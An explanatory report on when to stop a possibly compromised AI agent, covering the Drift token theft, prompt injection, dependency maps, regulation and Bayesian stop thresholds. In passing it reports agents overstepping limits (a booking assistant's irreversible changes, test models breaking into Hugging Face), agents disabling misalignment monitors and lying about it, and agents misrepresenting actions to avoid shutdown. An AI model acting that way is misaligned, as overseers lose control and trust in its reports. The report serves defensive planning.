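# Deciding to shut down operations when an AI agent inside them may be compromised

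## What is being decided, and what counts as compromise

Organisations now use AI agents for work that employees or ordinary software used to do, such as paying suppliers, changing code, answering customers and running equipment. Outsiders can hijack an agent, someone can tamper with one of its components, and sometimes an agent goes against its instructions with no attacker involved. When signs of this appear, someone in the organisation has to decide whether to stop the agent, and whether to stop the work that relies on it as well. Stopping may delay wages or deliveries unnecessarily, but carrying on may give a thief more time with access to the company's accounts.

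The person deciding whether to shut down rarely has the facts. On 20 August 2025, Salesloft announced a security issue with Drift, its AI chat agent, which companies use on their websites to talk to potential buyers. It asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, where many of them keep customer records. The announcement did not mention that thieves already held Drift's access tokens, the digital keys that let one program log in to another (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google later dated the start of the theft to 8 August. On 28 August, Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended its warning from the Salesforce connection to every token stored in or connected to Drift. A customer who read the first notice was therefore deciding about a theft that had begun twelve days earlier, and Google took another eight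 days to determine its extent.

Drift is an embedded agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions with its own access rights inside an operation that relies on it. A chatbot that only drafts text for an employee to send is not an embedded agent, because the employee takes the action. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes how developers build such systems. A large language model interprets the situation and picks the next step. Developers connect the model to tools, outside data sources, a memory and a planning process, and give it permissions to use other systems. The guidance advises organisations to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. If everyone did so, stopping an agent would seldom cause much disruption, but the guidance opens by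 noting that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence.

### Three kinds of compromise

An agent is compromised when it no longer acts for its operator. This can happen because an outsider is steering it, because someone has tampered with one of its components, or because the agent departs from its operator's wishes without anyone directing it to. A measure that ends one kind of compromise may not stop another.

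Attackers often steer an agent through text. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on in the same form, so it can mistake a command hidden in a web page or an email for an order from the operator. Security researchers call this prompt injection. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes an attacker who sent a message in Morse code over X, which led two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, to transfer cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000 out of a wallet. An agent can be steered without being altered itself. Stopping it ends the harm, and it may be safe to use again once the hostile text is gone, provided it has not saved the text to its memory. Other agents that read the same text remain exposed, and some of that text is on the open web. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes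 live sites that impersonate legitimate services to steer the agents that visit them.

An outsider can also steal the agent's access tokens and use them without the agent, as the Drift thieves did. Switching off the agent then achieves almost nothing, because the thief can keep using the tokens under the agent's name until someone revokes them. This route is simple, but it deserves attention. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 23 experts, notes that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and tampering with suppliers' software to sophisticated attacks on the model itself.

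ASD's guidance illustrates tampering with a realistic hypothetical. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it gains the agent's rights to alter contracts and approve payments. Replacing the model would not help, because the fault is in the tool. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes more generally that a planted instruction may sit in a plugin, a startup prompt, a memory database or a search index, and that an agent rebuilt around a fresh model can pick it up again. The paper's first step is therefore to withdraw the agent's credentials and its routes out of the network, which works even when nobody knows where the implant is. A tampered agent is comparatively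 easy to stop but hard to restart, because the fault returns when the agent is switched back on.

The plainest example with no attacker is an AI assistant that was booking gym classes for its user, described in an Australian news report that ASD (2026) commented on in August 2026. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules permitted. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The stakes can be far higher. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 models under test at the company broke out of their isolation and into another company's systems. In such cases there is no intruder to lock out and perhaps no faulty part to replace. Every copy that runs the same model on similar instructions may do the same thing, so halting only the copy that someone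 caught is a weak remedy. The operator cannot settle the matter by asking the agent either, since ASD warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown.

Some cases are harder to classify. An agent that faithfully carries out a dangerous order from a user entitled to give it is still acting for its operator, so it is not compromised, though Pustozerova and colleagues note that some threat models would still count this as a security incident. In a case from ASD's guidance, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has the permissions and complies. This is steering, because the employee works for the company but has no authority to give that order.

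In the first hour, the kinds of compromise are hard to tell apart. A payment to an unknown account looks the same whether a web page, a doctored tool or the agent's own shortcut caused it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) sorts incidents into accidental and adversarial so that planners can fit the response to each. That is sensible for planning, but the early response has to work whatever the cause. Revoking the agent's access rights comes closest to doing so, unless the agent has picked up keys that nobody gave it. Ending the agent's program, which is what most people picture when they hear "shut it down", leaves any stolen credentials usable.

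### Stopping the agent and stopping the operation

Operators can stop an agent without stopping the work around it. A partial stop removes some of the agent's powers while the operation continues. A full shutdown halts the agent and the operations that depend on it. Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations* reports that in the Drift case, Google revoked the affected tokens and disabled the link between Drift and Workspace email, while Salesforce and Salesloft revoked Drift's tokens and withdrew the app from Salesforce's marketplace. Companies temporarily lost a sales chatbot, but Salesforce and Workspace stayed on, so they still had their customer records and email.

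That was possible because little else in the business depended on the chatbot. In ASD's scenario, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs over time and trust them implicitly. Halting it without warning may stop payments or leave the other agents acting on outdated approvals. The operation can continue only if it has a fallback, meaning a way to run by hand or on a simpler system. Switching the agent off entirely and running on the fallback is the most extreme form of partial stop, because the work continues. Without a fallback, stopping the agent shuts down the whole operation, whether or not anyone intended that. The question then is whether the operation can reach a safe state, a condition in which people can leave it without causing further harm.

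### Four outcomes, and who pays for them

The choice to stop or continue meets a fact that the decision-maker does not yet know, and the two together give four outcomes.

| | The agent was compromised | The agent was not compromised |
|---|---|---|
| **Stopped** | The harm ends early. The operator loses the agent's work, and earlier victims keep their losses. | A false alarm. The operator loses output, and people who rely on the operation go without it. |
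| **Continued** | The harm goes on. Customers, suppliers and strangers often carry much of it. | The work goes on. The operator pays only for looking into the alarm. |

An operator suffers the losses from a needless shutdown immediately, while a missed compromise can mostly harm others. Salesloft ran Drift, but the stolen data belonged to its customers, and Google told CyberScoop that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list had no dealings with the agent. An operator that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to keep a suspect agent running too long. This bias can weaken or reverse when outsiders rely on the operation, because a needless shutdown then harms them too.

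How probable a compromise must be before a shutdown is worthwhile depends on how the losses in the table compare. An unnecessary shutdown can be very expensive, whereas an unnecessary escalation means waking a manager. So although Microsoft rightly tells teams that respond to AI incidents that escalating unnecessarily does little harm and escalating late can do severe harm, the same reasoning does not apply to shutdowns.

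An operator who stops an agent, searches and finds nothing may still not know whether it was a false alarm or they searched in the wrong place. A company that records the episode as a false alarm will be slower to stop an agent next time.

### Where the decision falls in incident response

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the third revision of SP 800-61, its guide to handling security incidents, in April 2025. The revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), divides the work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect are preparation, in which an organisation sets its policy, learns what risks it runs and puts safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover are the incident response itself, in which staff find and analyse possible attacks, act on them, and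 restore what was damaged. The organisation can apply lessons to all six functions at any time, whereas the 2012 edition left this to a phase after the incident. Under Detect, staff declare an incident by applying set criteria to what they know and assume, allowing for known false positives. Respond then begins with triage, in which they check that the incident is real and judge its severity and urgency. Next they contain the incident, which means preventing it from spreading, and remove its causes. Under Recover, they return to normal operations.

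Stopping an agent is a containment measure, so it formally belongs to Respond, after declaration and triage. But the operator of a fast-moving agent may have to decide before either step is complete. The guide allows this because its definition of an incident includes an event that "imminently jeopardizes" a system, as well as one that has already done damage. Microsoft goes further and puts containment before investigation on principle, with the investigation running alongside. Nelson and colleagues note that responders sometimes delay containment to learn more by watching the attacker, but that the delay can be dangerous because the attacker may reach other systems.

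The guide is harder to apply when an agent misbehaves without an attacker's involvement. All seven of its example incidents begin with an attacker's action. Its definition of an incident also includes violations of an organisation's security or acceptable-use policies, so an agent that broke such a policy unprompted would qualify. But if no written policy bars the booking assistant from touching other people's reservations, staff could watch it do so and have no criterion for declaring an incident.

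### What differs from a hacked server

Security teams have isolated hacked servers for decades, and much of that practice applies to compromised AI agents. Like ordinary malware, an agent works fast, but it is also unpredictable. Responders to a conventional attack can trace a known code path and replay what happened. Microsoft explains that with an AI system, the same prompt may produce something different tomorrow, and one gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first. Waiting to see what the agent does next therefore risks more harm, and each observation is less useful for predicting the next.

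A compromised agent is also hard to detect because it uses its own account to do the sort of thing it does every day. It may leave none of the signs that investigators look for on a hacked server, such as a login from abroad or a program nobody installed. The procurement agent's fraudulent approvals would produce audit logs that look legitimate, and ASD notes that detection tools tuned to normal behaviour may miss an impostor using an agent's identity until someone confirms an anomaly. A clean log is therefore weak evidence for letting a suspect agent continue.

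Stopping an agent may take more than unplugging a server, because the agent may run as many copies and may start sub-agents for parts of a task, sometimes where its operators can't see them. Pustozerova and colleagues describe systems in which a coordinating agent chooses its sub-agents while running, and in which malicious instructions can pass between agents through ordinary messages. An order to "stop the agent" is incomplete until someone has worked out which processes it covers, since one remaining copy with a shared memory or a shared key could keep the incident going.

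The agent may also hold the best evidence of what happened to it. Its memory, the text in its context and the record of its reasoning can show whether a web page steered it or a tool misled it. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that manipulated text may be gone after the incident, and that a compromised agent may alter logs to hide what it did. They want the full record kept in a form that nobody, including the agent, can tamper with. Cutting the power erases a server's working memory too, but with an agent, investigators may also be unable to reproduce the behaviour by running it again. An abrupt shutdown can therefore destroy the evidence needed to judge whether the shutdown was necessary. Responders can stop the agent from acting and still keep this evidence. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, recommends isolating a suspect agent by revoking its credentials, blocking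 its outgoing traffic and freezing its task queue, while responders copy the sealed environments in which it runs and preserve its memory.

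## Mapping what depends on the agent

Responders can revoke only the access rights they know about, and they cannot weigh the disruption a shutdown would cause without knowing who relies on the agent's work. Finding this out can take days, which they don't have during an incident. An operator therefore needs to prepare a dependency map beforehand that records what the agent can reach and what stops working without it.

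### Drawing up the map

Mapping starts with a list of agents, each with a named owner who knows what the agent is for and can be reached when something goes wrong with it. ASD recommends a trusted registry that ties each agent's identity to an approved role, and regular checks of that registry against the agents actually running. These checks can find agents that an accurate list of approved agents would miss. OpenAI, for example, found a copy of a model running days after it had shut the model down. ASD also recommends that systems refuse any agent or key that is not in the registry. An unlisted agent then fails when it is first deployed, while someone is around to find out why.

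For each agent, the owner then lists its credentials, its tools, its memory and the services it shares with other systems. The owner also names whoever can revoke each credential, who may well work for another company, and marks any keys that several agents share. ASD warns that shared keys are easier to steal. They also make a partial stop harder, because revoking one halts every agent that uses it. The list should include systems that the agent can reach but is not meant to use, which a list of its daily tasks would leave out. In one of ASD's scenarios, an attacker takes over a scheduling component inside a customer-support agent and moves from there to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

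The owner next traces who and what uses the agent's output. Some users are colleagues, but others are programs or agents that read a file every night, and the employee who set that up may have left. Access logs are therefore a better guide than interviews.

The next step is to find out what fails without the agent, and how soon. Each team can give a rough answer, but switching the agent off for a quiet afternoon gives a better one. Some systems will not visibly fail but will keep running on the last data they received, which can do more damage than stopping with an error message.

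Finally, the owner records the fallback for each task: who takes over, with what, at what pace and for how long. A fallback that handles a third of the usual volume builds up a backlog, so the map should give the date by which it must end.

### A wholesaler's map

This example uses an invented food wholesaler that supplies restaurants, schools and care homes. Its AI agent watches the stock, orders from suppliers, checks each invoice against the delivery and pays it. The purchasing manager owns the agent and drew up this map.

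| What the agent uses or produces | Who can cut it off | What fails without the agent | Fallback | How long the fallback lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account, for payments of up to £10,000 | Finance manager, through the bank | Supplier payments run late from the sixth working day | Two clerks pay 40 invoices a day by hand (the agent pays 150) | Six working days |
| Email and supplier websites, for ordering | IT contractor for email, each supplier for its own website | Fresh food runs out after two days, dry goods after three weeks | Three buyers order by phone | Two weeks, because the buyers have other work |
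| Stock records | IT contractor | From the next morning, sales staff sell goods that have run out | Warehouse staff count the fast-selling lines each evening | One week |
| Nightly list of expected deliveries | Purchasing manager | The warehouse does not know how many people to call in | A supervisor phones the largest suppliers | One week |
| Supplier file (bank details, prices, contacts), which the agent updates from suppliers' emails | IT contractor | Nothing, because staff can still read the file | None needed | No limit |

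The top row gives six days because the agent pays each invoice five working days before it is due, and two clerks working at full capacity can delay the first late payments from day six to day seven. When the agent stops, the company has already paid everything due in the next five days. From day six, 150 invoices fall due each day. The clerks pay 40 a day from the first day, so by the end of day six they have paid 240, which covers the 150 then due. By the end of day seven they have paid 280, but 300 have fallen due, so 20 are late.

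The clerks can do much better by choosing which invoices to pay first. Suppose 30 of the 150 come from fresh-food suppliers, who stop delivering when a payment is late. If the clerks pay those 30 first, they can keep the fresh food coming for as long as they can keep up the work, while the other suppliers wait. This only works if somebody has already written down which suppliers those are.

The manager found that the bottom row of the map was wrong when she asked a clerk to spend an afternoon paying invoices by hand. The clerk copied the account numbers from the supplier file, which the agent can write to. If an attacker has been steering the agent through fake supplier emails, some of those account numbers may already be the attacker's. The company could then stop the agent, switch to its manual fallback and still send money to the attacker.

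She had missed this because she had asked only what would happen if the agent went silent. In an ordinary outage, the file would just go out of date. For a compromise, she also needed to ask whether any fallback uses something the agent could have altered. Her remedy, which takes little work, is to keep a copy of the bank details that the agent cannot write to, and to phone the supplier on a number from the original contract before anyone changes an entry.

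### Impact tolerances

The map shows how long the wholesaler can cope without the agent, but not how long its customers can. Financial regulators make firms set that second limit in advance. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires a firm to identify its important business services and set an impact tolerance for each. The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) defines this as the maximum tolerable disruption to the service, measured in time and any other relevant unit. Disruption beyond that point could cause intolerable harm to clients or put the financial system at risk. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the FCA has welcomed tolerances that include transaction volumes or sums of money as well as time.

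The tolerance applies to a service, such as paying out a claim, not to the software behind it. This suits AI agents, because a client waiting for money does not care which program has stopped. The FCA's *SYSC 15A Operational resilience* requires the firm to document the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that deliver each service, in enough detail to find its weak points. If an outside supplier delivers part of the service, the FCA expects the firm to understand the supplier's arrangements too. The firm must review all this at least once a year and after any material change. It must also test whether it could stay within its tolerance in a severe but plausible disruption. The scenarios it should consider include the manipulation of critical data as well as the loss of a supplier, whereas the wholesaler's manager had thought only of losing the agent.

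Under the FCA's guidance, a firm should generally not stay within its impact tolerance if doing so would increase the risk of harm to its clients. The tolerance is therefore not a sufficient reason to keep a suspect agent running, even if stopping it could push the service past its limit. The guidance also allows a firm to resume a degraded service when that is better for clients than waiting for a full repair.

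The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) also applies to financial firms and asks them to analyse their impact tolerance, but its technology requirements are more specific than those in the British rules. Firms must map their critical information and computer systems and the links between them, identify every process that depends on an outside technology provider, and update these inventories at each major change. They must also build their network connections so that they can be "instantaneously severed or segmented", which prepares for the shutdown itself. The wholesaler's mistake would have broken another DORA rule, that switching to a backup system must not endanger the integrity or authenticity of data.

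Firms under the FCA's rules had until 31 March 2025 to finish their mapping and testing. A year later the regulator reported good progress, but recognised that many would struggle to stay within tolerance after a severe cyber attack or a major outage at a supplier. A compromised agent bought from a vendor could expose a firm to both at once.

The wholesaler is not a financial firm, so neither set of rules binds it, but it can use the same method. Suppose it decides that no care home should go more than two days without a fresh-food delivery. It can stop the agent and stay within that limit if its buyers order by phone. If the buyers are away, the fresh stock runs out after two days and the care homes start to run short soon afterwards. The FCA also tells firms to set tolerances with peak demand in mind, so the wholesaler should base its calculations on December.

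### How access to one chatbot spread

Many companies learned what their Drift chatbot could reach only after thieves stole its access tokens. Besides Salesforce, Krebs on Security lists Slack, Google Workspace, Amazon S3, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI among the services whose tokens were taken. Salesloft, the vendor, held its customers' tokens centrally, so one break-in gave access to the records of hundreds of customers. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruder was in Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company keeps its code, between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens from there.

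Cloudflare (2025), which runs internet infrastructure, kept its customer-support cases in Salesforce, and some customers had pasted passwords and access tokens into them. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 tokens for its own services and replaced them all. A map that recorded only that Drift could read Salesforce would have missed those tokens. A better map could have saved time in the clean-up, when staff had to work out which passwords and tokens to replace. It would not have prevented the theft, because the intruder copied the text of the cases in just over three minutes on 17 August, six days before anyone told Cloudflare that it was affected.

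Several companies could each cut off some of Drift's access. Readers can piece together the order in which they did so from Clari/Salesloft's notices, the account by Larsen and colleagues, and Salesforce's *Security Advisories*.

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they cut off | What stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft, with Salesforce | Drift's Salesforce tokens | Drift's link to Salesforce, until each customer reconnected it |
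| 27–28 August | Salesforce | Drift's connections to Salesforce, Slack and Pardot, a marketing product | The same link, now with no way to reconnect, and the links to Slack and Pardot |
| 28 August | Salesforce | All other Salesloft products | The exchange of records between Salesloft's sales software and Salesforce |
| 28 August | Google | Drift's connection to Google Workspace | Drift's access to customers' email |
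| 5 September | Salesloft | Drift itself | The chatbot on customers' websites |

Salesloft left its Drift chatbot running for sixteen days after its first notice. When it shut the chatbot down, it still could not cut off all access alone. It could cancel the tokens it managed centrally, but some customers had connected Drift to other services with their own keys, which they had to cancel at each service themselves. The map therefore needs a column for who can cut access.

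The 28 August cut probably had the widest effects on daily work, as it also reached companies that used Salesloft's sales software but had never used Drift. Their sales staff could still phone, send emails and import contacts from spreadsheets, but nothing they did reached Salesforce, and their sales forecasts were out of date or unavailable. Salesloft's other AI agents kept working on the last data they had received, so an agent that summarised deals could describe a deal as it had stood before the cut. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, later found no sign that the intruder had done more than look around in the sales software. Martin's *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations (Except Drift) Following Hacks* reports that Salesforce then reconnected Salesloft's other products but left Drift off. Before their records could sync again, customers had to reconcile what Salesloft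 and Salesforce had each recorded during the cut.

Drift came back on 16 September, after seven working days offline, though some of its connections took longer to restore. If the vendor of the wholesaler's agent were offline for as long, the wholesaler's clerks would make their first late payments on the last day of the outage.

Customers' own notices show how easily a company can overlook a connection. SpyCloud's *Salesloft Drift Incident* describes the firm as a former customer of Salesloft and Drift, yet it still had a Drift token to cancel when the news broke, and it had to tell its own customers that data about them was exposed. Secureworks, a security firm owned by Sophos, had removed its Drift chatbot and every connection to it in April 2025, according to Sophos (2025). Sophos still used Drift but had never linked it directly to Salesforce. It also asked the suppliers that handle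 its data whether Drift had exposed them, since a company can depend on an agent it has never bought. Elastic, a software company, had received no notice that it was affected, but it checked anyway and found that Drift's email connection had exposed one of its accounts.

As a precaution, Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from Salesforce, then reconnected them one at a time with new keys. That was reasonable for a company with a large security team. An operator without a reliable map may have to do the same only because it cannot tell which connections are safe, and it will lose services that had nothing wrong with them.

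### The responders' own tools

The people who investigate a compromise also depend on tools, which can fail when they are most needed. In July 2026, OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its responders used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, which they accessed over the internet. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

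The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. They ran it on their own machines, which kept the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials in it, inside the company. With it they did in hours what they say would usually take days. Hugging Face advises others to vet such a model and have it ready before an incident.

This is one company's experience, and providers may since have made exceptions for investigators. Many operators also lack the hardware or staff to run a large model themselves. They could instead ask their provider or a security firm in advance whether it will handle attack data, and test this with an old log. Either way, the map should include what the incident response depends on. If the wholesaler's IT contractor signs in through the same account system as the agent, revoking the agent's access too broadly could lock out the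 one person who can investigate. Phone numbers for suppliers and the bank should also be kept somewhere other than the email account the contractor will freeze.

### Whether people can still do the work

Many fallbacks rely on people doing the job by hand. On 19 March 2019, ransomware locked computers across Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees. Hydro isolated its plants from the network and switched to manual work wherever it could. Its smelters kept producing at close to normal rates, but the division that shapes aluminium into parts for customers ran at about half its capacity in the first days because its plants had lost their connection to the production systems. After a week that division was back to 70 to 80 percent, except for one unit that was almost at a standstill. Hydro estimated that the first week cost it 300 to 350 million kroner, roughly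 $35 million to $40 million.

Hydro could fall back on manual work, but how well it worked varied greatly between plants, and a single entry reading "manual operation" would have hidden that. It also depended on who remembered the old methods. The BBC reported that long-retired workers came back to help at some plants. Fewer such workers are available each year, and a company that has always used an agent for a task will have none.

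People who stay in the job can lose skill too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies that doctors carried out without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one growth of the kind that can turn cancerous in 28.4 percent of patients before the system arrived and in 22.4 percent afterwards. They were experienced specialists, and the drop appeared within months. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something else may explain part of the fall.

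An older experiment suggests that people who rely on automation lose thinking skills before manual ones. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with the thinking that the automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

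Neither study looked at office work, but the wholesaler has reason to worry about the same thing. Its clerks will probably still know how to enter a payment, but they may no longer notice that an invoice is for twice the usual amount or that a supplier has changed banks twice in a month. Noticing such problems is the skill the company most needs from them after a suspected compromise.

Regular practice is the obvious remedy. DORA requires firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year, and all but the smallest must include a switch to their backup systems. The FCA accepts tests on paper, in simulation or on live systems. A paper test would have missed both the problem with the wholesaler's supplier file and any slowness in the clerks' work. Having the clerks pay as many invoices as they can by hand one day a month would test both, and it would replace the guess of 40 invoices a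 day with a measured figure. If their pace had dropped to 20, the first late payments would come on day six, the same as with no clerks at all. Even if they paid only the fresh-food suppliers, they would fall behind on the sixteenth working day.

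## Whether an alarm justifies a stop

The wholesaler's dependency map shows roughly what it would cost to take the agent offline. When an alarm comes in, the purchasing manager has to weigh that cost against the chance that the agent is compromised and the damage it could do if left running. She will seldom be sure that it is compromised, but she can work out how likely that must be to justify a stop, and this threshold is often lower than people expect.

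### Signs of a compromise

Most evidence of a compromise consists of changed permissions, unusual access, unexplained network traffic, altered records or reports from outsiders. The events around the Hugging Face break-in included all five. OpenAI's technical report describes how agents under test took over Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software packages. On 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network entry points to see which ones respond. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had caused an Artifactory outage, staff found an unauthorised user account, add-on scripts that could run commands, and changes to the server's configuration. On 19 July the tool flagged unusual calls to the system that manages access rights. The next day OpenAI told Hugging Face about credentials it had found among files the agents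 had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in.

A warning sign is stronger evidence if it would rarely appear when nothing is wrong. Port sweeps are common in security testing, and these agents were taking a hacking test. An administrator account that nobody remembers creating has far fewer innocent explanations. At the wholesaler, the same five kinds of evidence might look like this.

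| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | Where to check without relying on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's payment limit has risen to £50,000 | The finance manager raised it for a large order | The bank's record of who changed it |
| The agent has opened the payroll files | A software update widened its searches | The IT contractor's access log |
| The agent is sending data to an unknown address | A supplier has moved its website | A phone call to the supplier |
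| Three suppliers' bank details changed overnight | The suppliers belong to one group, which changed banks | The copy that the agent cannot write to, and a phone call |
| A supplier complains that a payment never arrived | The bank is holding it for a routine check | The bank statement |

The quickest check is to ask the agent, but its answer is very weak evidence. *OpenAI Agents Silenced Security Team Alerts, Removed Misalignment Monitor* (Kovacs, 2026) reports two incidents in which OpenAI's coding agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of AI misbehaviour. One of the agents then falsely denied having removed a monitor. A denial is almost useless to the manager, because she would expect one from either a clean or a compromised agent. An admission is stronger evidence, although language models sometimes agree with whatever a question suggests.

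A clean log is weak evidence that an agent has not been compromised if the agent could have edited it. A suspicious entry still counts as evidence, because an agent hiding its actions would probably have deleted it. ASD (2026) recommends live monitoring, logs of what agents do, and alerts for anomalous or unauthorised behaviour. These measures are more useful if the agent cannot alter the records.

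Independent signs deserve extra weight. Two signs are independent if a mistake that produced one would not also produce the other. If the wholesaler's detector and its finance dashboard both read the same payment log, one faulty entry can set off both, and the manager has had only one warning. A supplier's phone call is a separate warning because it doesn't depend on that log. The match between OpenAI and Hugging Face was strong evidence for this reason. Besides the credentials, Hugging Face's own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the outside account where the agents had stored their files.

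### How likely a compromise is after an alarm

Suppose the wholesaler's agent becomes compromised on one day in 1,000, and the company's detector raises an alarm on 90 percent of those days and on 1 percent of clean days. When the detector raises an alarm, the agent probably isn't compromised, though many people would conclude that it probably is.

Over 100,000 days, a compromise begins on 100 and the detector catches 90 of them. The other 99,900 days are clean, and the detector raises a false alarm on 999 of them. That makes 1,089 alarms, of which 90 are real, or about one in twelve. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result for the probability p that the agent is compromised, given an alarm:

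p = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8.3%

The numerator is the chance of a compromise that sets off the alarm. The denominator is that chance plus the chance of a day with an alarm but no compromise. The wholesaler's figures are invented, but The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports a similar share in practice, with 5.8 percent of AI-related alerts being genuine.

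The one day in 1,000 is the base rate, and ignoring it is the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000) applied this to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small network that writes a million log entries a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised false alarms on one in 100,000 harmless entries, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it raised false alarms on one in 1,000 harmless entries, about 2 percent would be real. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, concluded that the problem remained two decades later.

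A company therefore gains more from cutting false alarms than from catching the last few compromises. If the wholesaler's detector caught every compromise, p would rise only from 8.3 to 9.1 percent. Cutting its false alarms by 90 percent instead would raise p to 47 percent.

Research in power stations and paper mills also suggested to Axelsson that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. He repeats old security lore that a burglar should break in during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. For the wholesaler's agent, the equivalent time would be the December rush. Attackers can also teach a detector that learns what is normal from recent activity to accept bad behaviour, by making it routine before they steal much.

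Odds make it easier to combine a second sign with the first. The alarm is 90 times as likely on a day when a compromise begins as on a clean day (90 percent against 1 percent), so it raises the odds of a compromise from 1 to 999 to 90 to 999. Suppose a supplier then phones to ask why someone has changed its bank details, and such a call is 20 times as likely if the agent is compromised. The odds become 1,800 to 999, a probability of 64 percent. The manager can multiply this way only if the two signs are independent. If the same change to the bank details set off the detector, the call adds much less evidence. The agent's denial multiplies the odds by roughly one, so it barely changes them.

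### How likely is likely enough

An 8.3 percent chance of compromise may justify a stop even without a second sign. Let S be the loss from stopping the agent, L the total loss if a compromised agent continues, and R the part of L that stopping cannot prevent, such as money already gone.

If the manager stops the agent, she pays S for certain, and loses R as well if the agent was compromised. Her expected cost is S + p·R. If she lets it continue, she loses nothing if the agent is clean and L if it is compromised, so her expected cost is p·L. Stopping is cheaper when S + p·R is less than p·L, which rearranges to:

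p > S / (L − R)

Suppose a stop costs the wholesaler £200,000 in overtime, spoiled food and lost orders. The agent can pay out up to £10,000 at a time, and nobody has limited the number of payments, so a thousand payments could total £10 million. If no money has gone out yet, R is zero and the threshold is £200,000 divided by £10 million, or 2 percent.

The manager should therefore stop the agent on the alarm alone, because continuing has an expected cost of about £830,000, four times the cost of stopping. The detector goes off about four times a year, so over three years the company would spend £2.4 million on twelve stops and prevent, on average, one £10 million theft. About eleven of those stops will be false alarms, and staff who have sat through them may find it hard to believe that the manager was right to stop the agent each time.

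The same rule is standard in other fields. *GenCast* (2023), a weather forecasting paper, traces it to work from 1952 and 1977 on when to prepare for bad weather. Under the rule, preparing is justified when the probability of bad weather exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss it avoids. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) covers cases where acting prevents only part of the loss, and its formula reduces to the one above. Doctors use a version too. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat a patient for malaria even when the disease is not very probable, because delay can kill, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy.

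A higher R raises the threshold for a stop, which can seem backwards. If a thief has already taken £8 million of the £10 million, only £2 million is left to save, and the threshold rises to 10 percent. The alarm alone would then no longer justify a stop. If the thief has copied the agent's keys, as in the Drift case, R equals L, and no probability is high enough to justify switching the agent off. Revoking the keys is a separate action with its own S and R.

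L is also easy to overstate. It should be the average loss across every kind of compromise that could set off the alarm, including minor ones. If only one compromise in ten leads to a £10 million theft and the rest cost little, L is about £1 million, the threshold is 20 percent, and the manager should not stop on the alarm alone. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) warns doctors about a related error. If they define a disease by the outcome that the treatment prevents, they count that outcome twice, once in the probability and once in the harm.

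The wholesaler can also change the threshold before any alarm sounds. A bank limit of £1.5 million a day would still cover the agent's usual 150 payments at the maximum amount. If staff could also be relied on to spot a theft within a day, L would fall to £1.5 million and the threshold would rise to 13 percent. The wholesaler could then investigate most alarms with the agent still running. A partial stop lowers the threshold by reducing S, so weaker evidence is enough to justify it.

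### Whether to check first

The manager may have an option between stopping the agent at once and letting it carry on. She could have a clerk phone the suppliers it paid this morning, and stop it only if the calls don't resolve her concern. A compromised agent would go on doing harm while the clerk made the calls.

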